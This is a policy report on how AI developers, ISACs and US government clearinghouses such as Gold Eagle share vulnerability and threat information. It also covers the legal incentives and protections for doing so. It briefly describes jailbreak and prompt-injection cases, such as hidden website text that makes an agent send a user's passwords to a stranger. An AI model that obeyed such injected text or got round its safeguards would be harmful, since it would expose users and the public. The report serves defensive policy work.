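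Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other questions that the launch left open:

- how the programme chooses which software to test;
- how long findings stay among participants before anyone else hears of them;
- whether a software company that learns of a flaw may tell its own customers;
- whether software makers have to write patches, or infrastructure operators have to install them.

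A software company's decision to join Gold Eagle could depend on the rule about telling customers. If the company learns about a flaw from Gold Eagle and cannot warn a hospital that runs the software, it could be in a worse position with that hospital than if it had found the flaw on its own.

### The doubts of August

A month after Gold Eagle launched, Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts what they expected of it. Several run or work for companies that sell security services, and some have projects that overlap with Gold Eagle. But they were specific, and officials have answered only some of their criticisms.

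The experts doubted that Gold Eagle could do much to reduce duplicate scanning. Katie Moussouris, who heads the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, pointed out that it can only coordinate those who join, and that other researchers will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought the clearinghouse could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

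They saw more value in ranking flaws and publicising patches. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a maintainer that one of 50 reported flaws is urgent. It can also advise a water company that can't replace an old control system on other ways to reduce the risk. Speed matters because attackers can now use AI to turn a new flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

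#### Too few people to handle the reports

The Software Engineering Institute runs the CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts would handle many of the cases. Moussouris said it did not have enough funding for a programme of this size and that reports might wait weeks or months for review. A spokesperson for the institute replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached the analysts.

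That should help with sorting, which may be the easier part. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thought that concern about validation was already a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at using models to separate real flaws from false ones. But someone still has to talk to the maintainer, agree on a publication date and make sure that the patch works. At a conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" (*AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026), which amounts to accepting that many flaws will wait.

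The main question for volunteer maintainers is whether Gold Eagle will bring them help or just more reports. On the July press call, a White House official promised the administration's "full support" for open-source maintainers, and officials said engineers would help fix flaws, but they did not give a budget or the number of engineers. A validated report with a tested patch would save a volunteer a lot of work, but finding and forwarding flaws faster without providing the engineers would add to the backlog.

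#### Overlap with existing programmes

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. He noted that Congress had assigned CISA to raise awareness of vulnerabilities, and that the administration had since cut the agency's staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA. Moussouris added that researchers and software makers had trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades, while the Treasury had neither those relationships nor experience with this work.

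The Treasury has close ties to large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos. That is a reason to involve the Treasury, but a weaker reason to put it in charge of flaws in hospital and electricity software.

CISA said that Gold Eagle supplements existing work by adding another way to report flaws. VINCE remains CISA's main tool for coordinated disclosure, and private programmes continue as before. This is reassuring for researchers who already use VINCE, but it also makes Gold Eagle's contribution look smaller, since much of what the White House presented in July as a new model of cyber defence seems to be a faster intake system for an older programme.

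Gold Eagle should at least reduce the number of duplicate reports that reach CISA's analysts. It will not slow the growth of the CVE catalogue much if most of that growth comes from real flaws, because each of those still needs its own entry.

Industry has built clearinghouses too. Cybersecurity Dive describes Akrites, which the Linux Foundation created with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Athena, which Chainguard launched with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat have a third, Lightwell. Chainguard's Lorenc expected these projects to cooperate and imagined a flowchart showing whom to tell first about each flaw, but nobody has published one. Until someone does, a finder may report the same flaw to several clearinghouses, which would recreate the duplication these projects were meant to remove.

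ISACs could pass on Gold Eagle's warnings to the companies in their sectors, but the warnings are useful only to companies that can act on them. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organisations still lack the basic processes for handling vulnerabilities. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued guidance for software makers on how to receive and fix reported flaws, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The guidance addresses the right problem, but small companies may still have too few engineers to follow it.

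#### One store of unrepaired flaws

Moussouris also warned that the VINCE database would attract hackers. A spy who broke into it would find the flaws in one place, with notes on which were most serious, instead of having to search a thousand projects for them.

This danger grows as Gold Eagle receives more reports, because a larger store is more valuable to a thief. The administration has acknowledged the risk of leaks, but it has not described how it protects the store. Hackers also hit the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The incident may make companies less willing to send flaws to a programme that the Treasury runs, though it is not evidence about the security of VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon hosts.

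However, large stores of unrepaired flaws exist even without Gold Eagle. In November, by its own count, Anthropic had reported more than 4,400 flaws that had no known patch, and it held many more that it had not yet reported. Keeping records of flaws at several companies limits what a thief can get from one break-in but gives thieves more places to try. Participants could reduce the risk by sending the clearinghouse only flaws that need national coordination and deleting the technical details once most users have installed the patch.

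Companies also have to be willing to contribute. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that industry participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. This is partly because Gold Eagle depends on the legal protections of the 2015 Act.

### Results since the launch

The government has apparently not published any figures on Gold Eagle's results, such as how many reports it has received, how many were real or duplicated, or how many led to a patch. In August, Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline so that they could later tell whether the programme had helped. The government could publish figures on results without identifying any flaw, as Anthropic does on its dashboard. Anthropic's figures have errors, but outsiders could find some of them because the company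 published the numbers.

A case from October 2026 shows how disclosure can work for an exceptionally serious flaw. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of the world's websites. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and another like it. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

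PHP's maintainers led the repair. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme spent two months helping to coordinate the response, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). Wiz and Cloudflare helped with research and testing, and prepared protections before the announcement. OpenAI and its partners also brought in CISA, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk does not mention Gold Eagle, although the clearinghouse was meant to handle flaws like this one, found with AI in widely used software.

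The maintainers released the patches on 21 October, but attackers had already started trying to exploit the flaws. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026) reports that on 26 October CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to install the patches.

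It is unclear how the first attackers learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked the details, or the attackers may have found the flaws themselves, as Wiz and the other researcher did. They may also have started looking after the PHP Foundation warned on 20 October that a critical patch was coming. If the details leaked, too many people knew them, but if the attackers found the flaws themselves, the two months of preparation gave them more time to do so. Either way, the preparation probably helped, because some protections were ready when the attacks increased.

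OpenAI has since proposed a broader framework in which maintainers, AI developers, security companies and agencies would prepare for disclosures together. This is realistic for the few flaws that threaten much of the internet. In the PHP response, several companies and government agencies took two months to deal with two flaws, so most of the thousands of flaws on Anthropic's list will have only a volunteer and a suggested patch.

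## How do these channels fit with existing sector information-sharing organisations?

Banks, hospitals and utilities use Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) to warn one another about attacks, so ISACs already reach many of the people who might need a developer's warning. A hospital, for example, has no agreement with CAISI and no seat at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). If attackers start exploiting a flaw in its software, its security staff will probably hear about it from the software's maker, CISA or an ISAC. However, ISACs' methods are much better suited to some of the information developers hold than to the rest.

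### What an ISAC does

The idea of sector information-sharing organisations dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The directive encouraged the private companies that owned most of this infrastructure to create a centre that would collect information about attacks, analyse it, remove sensitive details and pass it on to other companies and the government. Industry could decide how the centre would work, and companies could also keep talking to the government directly through bilateral channels.

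The directive described a single centre, but industry created one for each sector. The financial sector founded the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Technology companies founded the IT-ISAC in 2000, and the health sector founded what is now Health-ISAC in 2010. Health-ISAC's members include hospitals, insurers and makers of drugs and medical devices.

Most ISACs are non-profits funded largely by their members. In a routine case, a bank's security team finds a fake login page that is stealing customers' passwords. The team sends FS-ISAC the page's address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file behind it, which security staff call indicators of compromise. The ISAC's analysts compare these with other reports and may find that two more banks have seen the same thing. They then write an alert that recommends what to block without naming the banks. Other members load the indicators into their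 security systems, often automatically.

Anonymity matters because a bank that admits to an attack may worry about its customers, share price and regulator. The analysts are useful because a busy security team can't tell from a raw list of suspicious addresses which ones are urgent.

Alerts can also cover policy. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* told water companies about a new government forum. It included a list of further reading and a note from WaterISAC's analysts on a weakness they saw in the plan. Its "TLP:CLEAR" label meant anyone could read and share it.

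TLP stands for the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a message. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Label | Who may see the information | What a health ISAC might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of a hospital that is under attack |
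| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Details of an unpatched flaw in a patient-records system |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Signs that attackers got in through a billing company |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A list of addresses that are sending malicious email |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install a published patch |

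The labels work because members trust one another to follow them. They have no legal force of their own, though an ISAC can write them into its membership rules and expel a company that ignores them. They restrict only who may see a message, while the FMF's agreement also restricts what the reader may do with it.

ISACs also exchange information with government and one another. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes trusted processes through which officials send sensitive intelligence to ISACs and receive information in return. The National Council of ISACs connects the sectors, so a warning from a bank can reach a hospital.

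### Where frontier AI fits badly

Most members of an ISAC are targets of attacks. The same criminals attack many hospitals, for example, so each hospital benefits when another describes an attack. Frontier developers are targets too, because spies and competitors want to steal their models. If someone breaks into one developer's network, the others can use the attacker's addresses and files to check for the same attacker, as banks would. An ISAC could handle this kind of information with almost no changes.

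In other cases, the risk comes from the developer's own model, and the developer has a test result to share. For example, a hospital might receive two alerts on the same morning. The first names a flaw in its patient-records software, lists the affected versions and links to a patch. The hospital's technicians can check which version they run and install the patch that night. The second reports that an unreleased AI model has scored higher than most virologists on questions about growing dangerous viruses. The technicians have nothing to install, but the doctors might review their plans for an outbreak. They would do that better with guidance from a health agency, which would know whether the score reflected a real danger.

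The developer can respond to the biological score by strengthening its safeguards or delaying the release. Government biosecurity specialists can check the result, and companies that sell synthetic DNA might screen orders more carefully. A cybersecurity alert to every hospital would reach few of these people and would spread a sensitive finding widely.

Information about hacking capabilities is easier for an ISAC to use. If a developer learns that its model can turn a newly published patch into a working attack within minutes, a bank's head of security can decide, preferably before the model's release, to install urgent patches in hours instead of weeks. The bank can do this even though there is no malicious address to block. An ISAC's analysts can help by explaining what the result means for the systems their members run. For example, they could turn a hacking benchmark score, which would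 mean little to a water company, into a warning that remote access to its pumps needs a second password.

ISACs could also give developers information that they can't get by testing their models. Victims see what attackers did with a model, but only the developer can see the accounts and conversations on its service. A bank that catches unusual malicious code could send it to the developer, who might find the account that produced it and look for other targets. The exchange would work less well for open-weight models, because people can run them without the developer seeing anything.

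The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot on 3 September with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The partners plan to explore how AI can help these governments and infrastructure organisations defend themselves and respond to threats. A channel for warnings about OpenAI's own models would need different rules, but the pilot could help OpenAI and the ISAC build the personal contacts that such a channel would need.

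AI is also not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the United States officially recognises. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the government to add AI to the list and put CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. AI companies would then have access to more federal services and tools. This would help them defend against attacks, but it wouldn't settle who should receive the results of a test of a model's biological capabilities.

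### The AI-ISAC that the government planned

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a new AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. The plan gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, together with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. This is a good combination in theory, because CAISI tests models and CISA knows the companies that run infrastructure.

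Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that an AI ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief the government. Agencies could then warn businesses about new phishing methods, autonomous malware or vulnerabilities in models. It would resemble a sector ISAC more than its name suggests, because most of this information concerns attacks and ways to stop them. Results from tests of biological or chemical capabilities would still have to be shared another way.

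On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA and later its acting director, told an industry conference that a draft memo on how to set up the centre was circulating among agencies and that officials were considering several options. He gave no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he called the memo "pre-decisional" and said the most important task was to find the right balance between government and industry leadership.

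Andersen worried mainly about duplication. He did not want the centre to closely resemble what companies already had, and he hoped to design it well enough that industry would not feel the need to form a parallel group later.

One organisation was already using the name "AI-ISAC". *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release carried by KTLA, invited people to its online launch on 23 October 2025. The release said the organisation would monitor physical and cyber threats as well as AI, and two of the speakers were former DHS officials. This AI-ISAC appears to be separate from the federal project, so a company asked to share data with "the AI-ISAC" should check which one is meant.

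The government does not appear to have launched its own AI-ISAC by late November 2026, sixteen months after the plan, though officials were still discussing the problem it was meant to address. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the White House task force met on 12 November and heard about progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The administration's account, as relayed by CNA, did not mention an AI-ISAC.

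The IT-ISAC had objected to a separate ISAC for AI from the start. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. In its view, an ISAC should look at all the threats its members face and help them decide which to deal with first. The IT-ISAC already had dedicated forums for AI threats, and the government could immediately share any intelligence on them through existing channels.

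The argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A bank that receives a fake email needs to know how to recognise and block it, whether a person or a model wrote it. If there were a separate AI-ISAC, the bank might get two alerts about the same campaign. The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new organisation could compete with it for members and government attention, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

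The comparison with phishing is less convincing for information about the models themselves. A frontier developer can change its model, close an account or warn a competitor that a jailbreak works, whereas no single company supplies phishing. The developers who need to know about the jailbreak are a much smaller group than an ISAC's usual audience, and they need the actual prompts. The IT-ISAC could create a restricted group for them, but it would duplicate much of what the FMF already does.

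Whoever runs an AI-ISAC will also need staff. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. CISA was trying to hire in February. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force by November, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. The same weakness would affect an AI-ISAC that relied on CISA to carry its warnings to hospitals and utilities.

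### CISA's playbook and the new councils

CISA had already written instructions for sharing AI security information. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, is for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group through which CISA works with technology and infrastructure companies. CISA prepared it after two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies practised responding to an AI security incident. About 150 AI specialists contributed.

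The playbook has checklists of what a company should tell CISA about an incident or vulnerability involving an AI system. CISA can then compare the report with others, add what the government knows and send advice to those who need it, using TLP labels to control further sharing. The playbook also encourages companies to share signs of malicious activity before an incident occurs, so it is useful for some precursor events.

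The guide gives practical advice on handling attacks on AI systems, and ISACs could adapt it easily. It is written for security analysts and incident responders, so it is less useful to a company that has just tested whether its model can help with a chemical weapon. It is also voluntary, and its checklist cannot make up for a shortage of CISA staff to read the replies.

Industry and government also need a place to discuss longer-term plans. For nearly twenty years they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), under which each sector had a council that met officials in private. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, with notice given on 12 March, according to the archive note on CISA's *CIPAC 2022 Charter Renewal* (2023). CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that infrastructure owners felt blindsided and that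 many lost access to threat intelligence and support they relied on. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reported that the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS could restore legal protections.

The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which DHS established through a notice on 1 July 2026 and CISA manages. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, a reprint of the agency's announcement, lists four types of council: those for sectors, industries, regions and problems that affect several sectors. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it.

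The cross-sector and industry councils could suit AI developers. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, explains in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms support many sectors but had no obvious place in the old system. Another former CISA employee suggested a cross-sector council on AI threats in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. In such a council, a developer could tell banks, hospitals and utilities what a new generation of models was likely to do, and they could say how long they would need to prepare.

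That would be useful well before a release. But a council is unsuited to urgent warnings, because its job is to advise. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the notice, says that a council gives the government advice and recommendations. An ISAC has analysts who can send an alert the same day.

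Two features of the councils could make companies hesitate to speak freely. First, sectors used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final decision and can remove members. FDD thought this might help CISA bring people together faster in an emergency, but Murray, who now runs a non-profit for cross-sector coordination, warned that it could add bureaucracy and reduce the independence that made discussions candid. Second, the notice left out many of the detailed rules on meetings, records and ethics in CIPAC's charter, so companies have to wait for bylaws to learn how the councils will work.

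The second is disagreement over legal protection. FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's protections. WaterISAC's analysts wrote that it lacks the liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. They may have meant different things by protection. DHS exempted the new councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise require public notice of meetings and public records. That exemption keeps a meeting private, but it doesn't stop a regulator from acting on what someone says there or stop anyone from requesting records under the freedom of information law.

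### One warning, four designs

Officials could connect developers to the rest of the economy in at least four ways. They could create the AI-ISAC, set up an AI group inside an existing ISAC, use the FMF as a hub with links to the ISACs, or run everything through a government clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle. Parts of the last three already exist. None has published results that allow a direct comparison, so the differences below are judgements based on each body's membership and purpose.

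Suppose a developer notices that criminals have jailbroken its model and are using it to break into hospitals through a previously unknown flaw in a popular remote-access program. The developer closes their accounts, but they may already be using a competitor's model. Other developers need details of the jailbreak, the maker of the program needs the technical details of the flaw, and hospitals need to know which addresses to block and whether to switch the program off until a patch is ready.

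If there were a new AI-ISAC, the developer would send it one report. Its analysts would share the jailbreak with other developers under a restrictive TLP label and contact the program's maker, perhaps with CISA's help. They would also write a separate alert for Health-ISAC to pass to hospitals. In principle, the AI-ISAC could reach all three groups, including developers such as xAI that don't belong to the FMF. But its first analysts would need time to learn whom to call and to earn companies' trust. Going through an extra organisation could also delay the alert to hospitals, and a few hours could matter during an attack.

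An AI group inside the IT-ISAC could start sooner, since the staff, rules and links to other sectors are already in place. Its analysts could send the attackers' addresses to Health-ISAC through the National Council of ISACs, and Health-ISAC could tell hospitals what to do about the remote-access program. The jailbreak would be harder to share, because a developer might hesitate to give working prompts to an organisation with many members outside AI, even if the AI group promised to keep them within the group. The developer might send only a summary, which would protect hospitals but leave competitors without enough detail to know what to test.

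The FMF's members could quickly check the jailbreak on their own models. The FMF could then send Health-ISAC a shorter warning without the prompts, if its agreement allowed that. But it would need analysts who understand how hospitals work, or a standing arrangement with ISACs that have them. Developers outside the FMF might not be told about the jailbreak at all.

A government clearinghouse would help most with the software flaw. Gold Eagle could check it, bring in the program's maker and help distribute a patch, while officials compared the attack with secret intelligence. They might recognise the criminals or discover that a foreign government was involved. But Gold Eagle has no announced role in sharing jailbreaks, so the developer would have to warn its competitors separately. The developer might also be cautious about sending the government a report on how its own product had helped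 someone attack hospitals.

| Design | Recipients | Speed | Trust | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI-ISAC | Potentially all developers, sector ISACs and agencies | Slow to set up, with an extra step before alerts reach each sector | Has to be earned from the beginning | High, unless existing groups hand over some of their work |
| AI group in an existing ISAC | Technology companies first, then other sectors | Fast for technical indicators | Established among security teams, less certain for jailbreaks | Low for attacks, but some overlap with the FMF |
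| FMF as hub | Six developers first, then ISACs if the members agree | Fast between developers, untested beyond them | Strongest between members, weaker for outsiders | Low, if ISACs write the alerts for their sectors |
| Government clearinghouse | Software makers, agencies and infrastructure companies | Depends on staff and on how quickly officials approve an alert | Mixed, because companies may fear regulators and leaks | Low in theory, though private clearinghouses already do similar work |

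Using the FMF and the existing ISACs together looks best for this warning. The FMF would handle the jailbreak, Health-ISAC would write to hospitals, and the developer would report the flaw to the program's maker, with help from CISA or Gold Eagle if needed. Each group would receive only what it could use, and nobody would have to build a new organisation. However, the FMF would have to change its rules on sharing with outsiders and let other developers receive warnings.

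The case for a new AI-ISAC is stronger if the FMF won't make those changes, because six companies could then decide which of their competitors hear about a dangerous jailbreak. An AI-ISAC with open membership would at least give smaller developers a way to receive warnings, though it would still have to persuade the largest developers to contribute.

Adding organisations makes more work for the people who read the alerts. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that on 25 November 2026 another cross-sector group, which already had nearly 50 large companies as members, expanded into healthcare and five other sectors. The group has its own two-way channel with ISACs and has published its own advice on AI threats. A large bank can employ people to follow all these groups and compare their alerts, but a rural hospital with one technician can't,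 and it may not belong to an ISAC at all. In the invented case, the hospital's best protection would probably come from the maker of the remote-access program, if that company can patch the hospital's machines automatically.

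## What discourages developers from sharing, and how far does the law protect them?

ISACs, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and government clearinghouses can pass on a warning only if a developer decides to give one. Before it does, its lawyers will ask who could use the information against the company. US law protects companies fairly well when they share details of cyberattacks or software flaws, but much less when a developer tells officials about a dangerous capability of its own model.

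### Reasons to keep quiet

Suppose a developer's testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a new model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The company can strengthen the model's safeguards without telling anyone. If it also tells the government, it takes on several risks:

- If someone later uses the model to cause an outbreak, victims could cite the report as proof that the company knew of the danger.
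- Officials could use the report to delay the launch or open an investigation.
- The report may reveal how the company trains and protects its models, which competitors would like to know.
- A leak or a public-records request could put the finding in the news before the company has fixed the problem.

Telling other developers adds a risk under competition law, particularly if the companies then agree on which requests their models should refuse.

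Most of these worries are older than frontier AI. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel supplier, many companies worried that giving federal agencies details of incidents would cause trouble with regulators and expose their data. More recently, in June 2026, a finding by Amazon's researchers reached the Treasury, and a Commerce Department directive then led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had not reported the problem itself, but other developers could conclude that telling one agency about a flaw may lead to an order from another.

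A developer might also be sued for sharing a report, either by a customer whose data it contained or by a business partner whose confidentiality agreement it broke. But a developer with an alarming test result probably worries more that victims will sue over harm the model caused and use the report as evidence. Existing law offers much less protection against those suits.

### Why each company waits for the others

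Even without legal risks, companies would probably share too little, because most of the benefit goes to others. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn described this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), when the US government was encouraging companies to join ISACs.

In a simplified version of their model, two companies each spend an amount *x* on security and pass on a fraction *θ* of what they learn. The first company's protection is its own spending plus whatever it gets from the second, so its total cost is:

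C₁ = L · p(x₁ + θ₂x₂) + x₁

Here L is the loss from a successful attack and p is the probability of one. Spending more on protection lowers p, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

Suppose each company reaches that point with $9 million of protection. Without sharing, each has to spend the full amount itself. If both share half of what they learn, each can get the same protection by spending $6 million, a third less, because it gets the equivalent of $3 million from the other.

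However, the first company's own sharing, θ₁, doesn't lower its costs, because it helps only the second company. If sharing costs anything, even a lawyer's time, the first company does best by sharing nothing and relying on whatever the second shares. The second has the same incentive, so neither shares and both go back to spending $9 million. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that companies need some added incentive to share.

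Frontier developers have an extra reason to hold back, since a warning may help a competitor sell a better product. But a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, so each also has an interest in the others' safety. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) deal with one another repeatedly, and they could stop helping a member that never contributes. That works only if members can see who sends what, and the FMF has not disclosed whether they can.

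Federal agencies can't apply the same pressure with cyber threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) does not let them require a company to provide such information in order to receive it or to win a federal contract (U.S. Code, title 6). Congress chose to reduce the risks of sharing without rewarding it, so a company that shares nothing can still receive warnings.

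The model also predicts that companies will spend less on their own security when others share with them. A developer might therefore do less red-teaming if government testers find its flaws for free. OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 gives little sign of this, because the company also ran thousands of hours of other tests on its biological safeguards. But it might have run more without the institute's help.

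### Can the government keep the information safe?

A developer also has to trust the recipient's security. On 24 November 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that intruders had accessed some of its systems. FinCEN took systems offline, and the FBI and CISA joined the investigation (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). Investigators had found no evidence that the intruders reached FinCEN's main databases of bank reports and company owners.

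The Treasury also runs Gold Eagle, but there is no public sign that the intrusion affected it. The incident still matters to a company deciding what to send to the government. Markovic (2026), in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty*, described it as one of a string of federal breaches, and Greig noted that Chinese state-backed groups were accused of breaking into the Treasury several times in 2024 and 2025. Such attackers would want a list of unpatched flaws or a working jailbreak.

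A developer that doubts the government's security can usually stop sharing or send less detail, whereas banks have to file reports of suspicious transactions even if they doubt FinCEN's security. The developer could also show officials a result on its own computers without giving them a copy. That would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder for officials to check the result later or compare it with other companies' findings.

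### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act covers two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Companies may share both kinds with one another or with the government, even if another law would forbid it. They may share it only to protect a computer system or the information on it, and they must first remove personal details that they know are not directly related to the threat. The table lists the main protections in the U.S. Code.

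| Worry | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving the information | A company that shares with the federal government generally has to use an approved process |
| Public-records requests | Officials must withhold the information under federal, state and local disclosure laws | The company may hold other documents about the same problem that the Act does not cover |
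| Regulators | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action against them | It may inform new cybersecurity rules, and unlawful activity is not protected |
| Trade secrets | Sharing with the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege | Existing contracts, including confidentiality agreements, still apply |
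| Competition law | Companies may exchange the information and help one another deal with cyber threats | They may not fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or swap plans for future competition |

Officials outside network defense may also use the information to investigate certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets, and to prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm.

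The Act's protection from lawsuits covers only suits over "the sharing or receipt" of information. If hackers steal a hospital's patient records, patients can still sue the hospital for poor security, even if it told CISA about the attack. The Act also doesn't clearly stop the patients' lawyers from asking a court for the hospital's own records of what happened.

#### The address on the report

A company sharing information with the federal government is normally protected from lawsuits only if it uses a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA has carried out DHS's duties under the Act since it was created in 2018 (CISA, 2024). Workplace Privacy Report's *Federal Agencies Offer Guidance on Sharing Information About Cyber Threats* (2016) lists the approved routes as an automated feed, a web form, email to DHS, and sharing through an ISAC or similar organisation.

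AI developers often send information to bodies outside DHS. The voluntary practices of October 2026, for example, encourage them to share incident details with CAISI and an AI security centre at the NSA. The president can approve an additional process at another agency, but the Act excludes the Defense Department, including the NSA. A developer that shares directly with CAISI or the NSA centre may therefore have no protection from a lawsuit over the sharing, even if the information qualifies.

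The Act exempts regulated companies that discuss a cyber threat with their own federal regulator. That helps banks, but frontier AI has no dedicated federal regulator. Another exception allows follow-up conversations with agencies about an indicator that a company has already shared. Under this wording, a developer could send a report to CISA first and then discuss it with CAISI. This precaution would take little effort, although lawyers would need to confirm that the conversation stayed within the exception.

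### Four reports a developer might make

Whether these protections apply depends on the Act's definitions. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify one of several things, including a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, suspicious probing of a network, or the harm that an incident caused or could cause. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks an attacker's address. The term excludes measures that seriously damage someone else's system without permission.

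Much then depends on the meaning of "security control", which the Act defines as a control that protects a computer system or its information from unauthorised efforts to harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability. A security vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat such a control.

| What the developer reports | Does the Act cover it? | How certain is the answer? |
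|---|---|---|
| An attack on the developer's network | Yes | Settled by the definitions |
| A software flaw found by a model | Yes | Settled by the definitions |
| A way past a model's safeguards | It depends on what the safeguards protect | Inference |
| A biological capability result | Almost certainly not | Inference, but a strong one |

For an attack on the network, the attackers' addresses, their methods and a description of the stolen files all fit easily. Stolen model weights also fit, because they are information stored on the developer's computers.

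A flaw in a web browser is a security vulnerability whether a person or a model found it, so a developer could have clear protection for reporting it. The Act is less likely to protect a broader statement about the model's abilities, such as its score on a hacking test, because that doesn't describe a particular flaw or attack. Yet officials may care most that a model can find flaws in every major operating system, which would also explain why its developer is reporting so many.

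Jailbreaks are the hardest case. If hidden text on a website makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger, the safeguard that failed was protecting information on a computer system, so the Act very probably covers the technique. If a jailbreak instead makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, the computer system still works normally and the user has not stolen private data from it. The safeguard was there to protect people elsewhere, so it may not be a security control under the Act. The developer could argue that the user interfered with the system's integrity by making it do something forbidden, but cautious lawyers would not want to rely on this argument.

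Information about a jailbreak that unlocks a model's hacking skills has a better claim to protection. Attackers could use the jailbreak against other computer systems, so the developer might describe it as part of a cyber threat to those systems. This argument would be easier to make if someone had already used the jailbreak in an attack than if only testers had found it.

The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. This exclusion could apply to some attempts to copy a model by sending it millions of questions, although a business customer's contract may not count as consumer terms. If the exclusion applies, developers who warn one another about the copying would not be covered by the Act's exemption from competition law.

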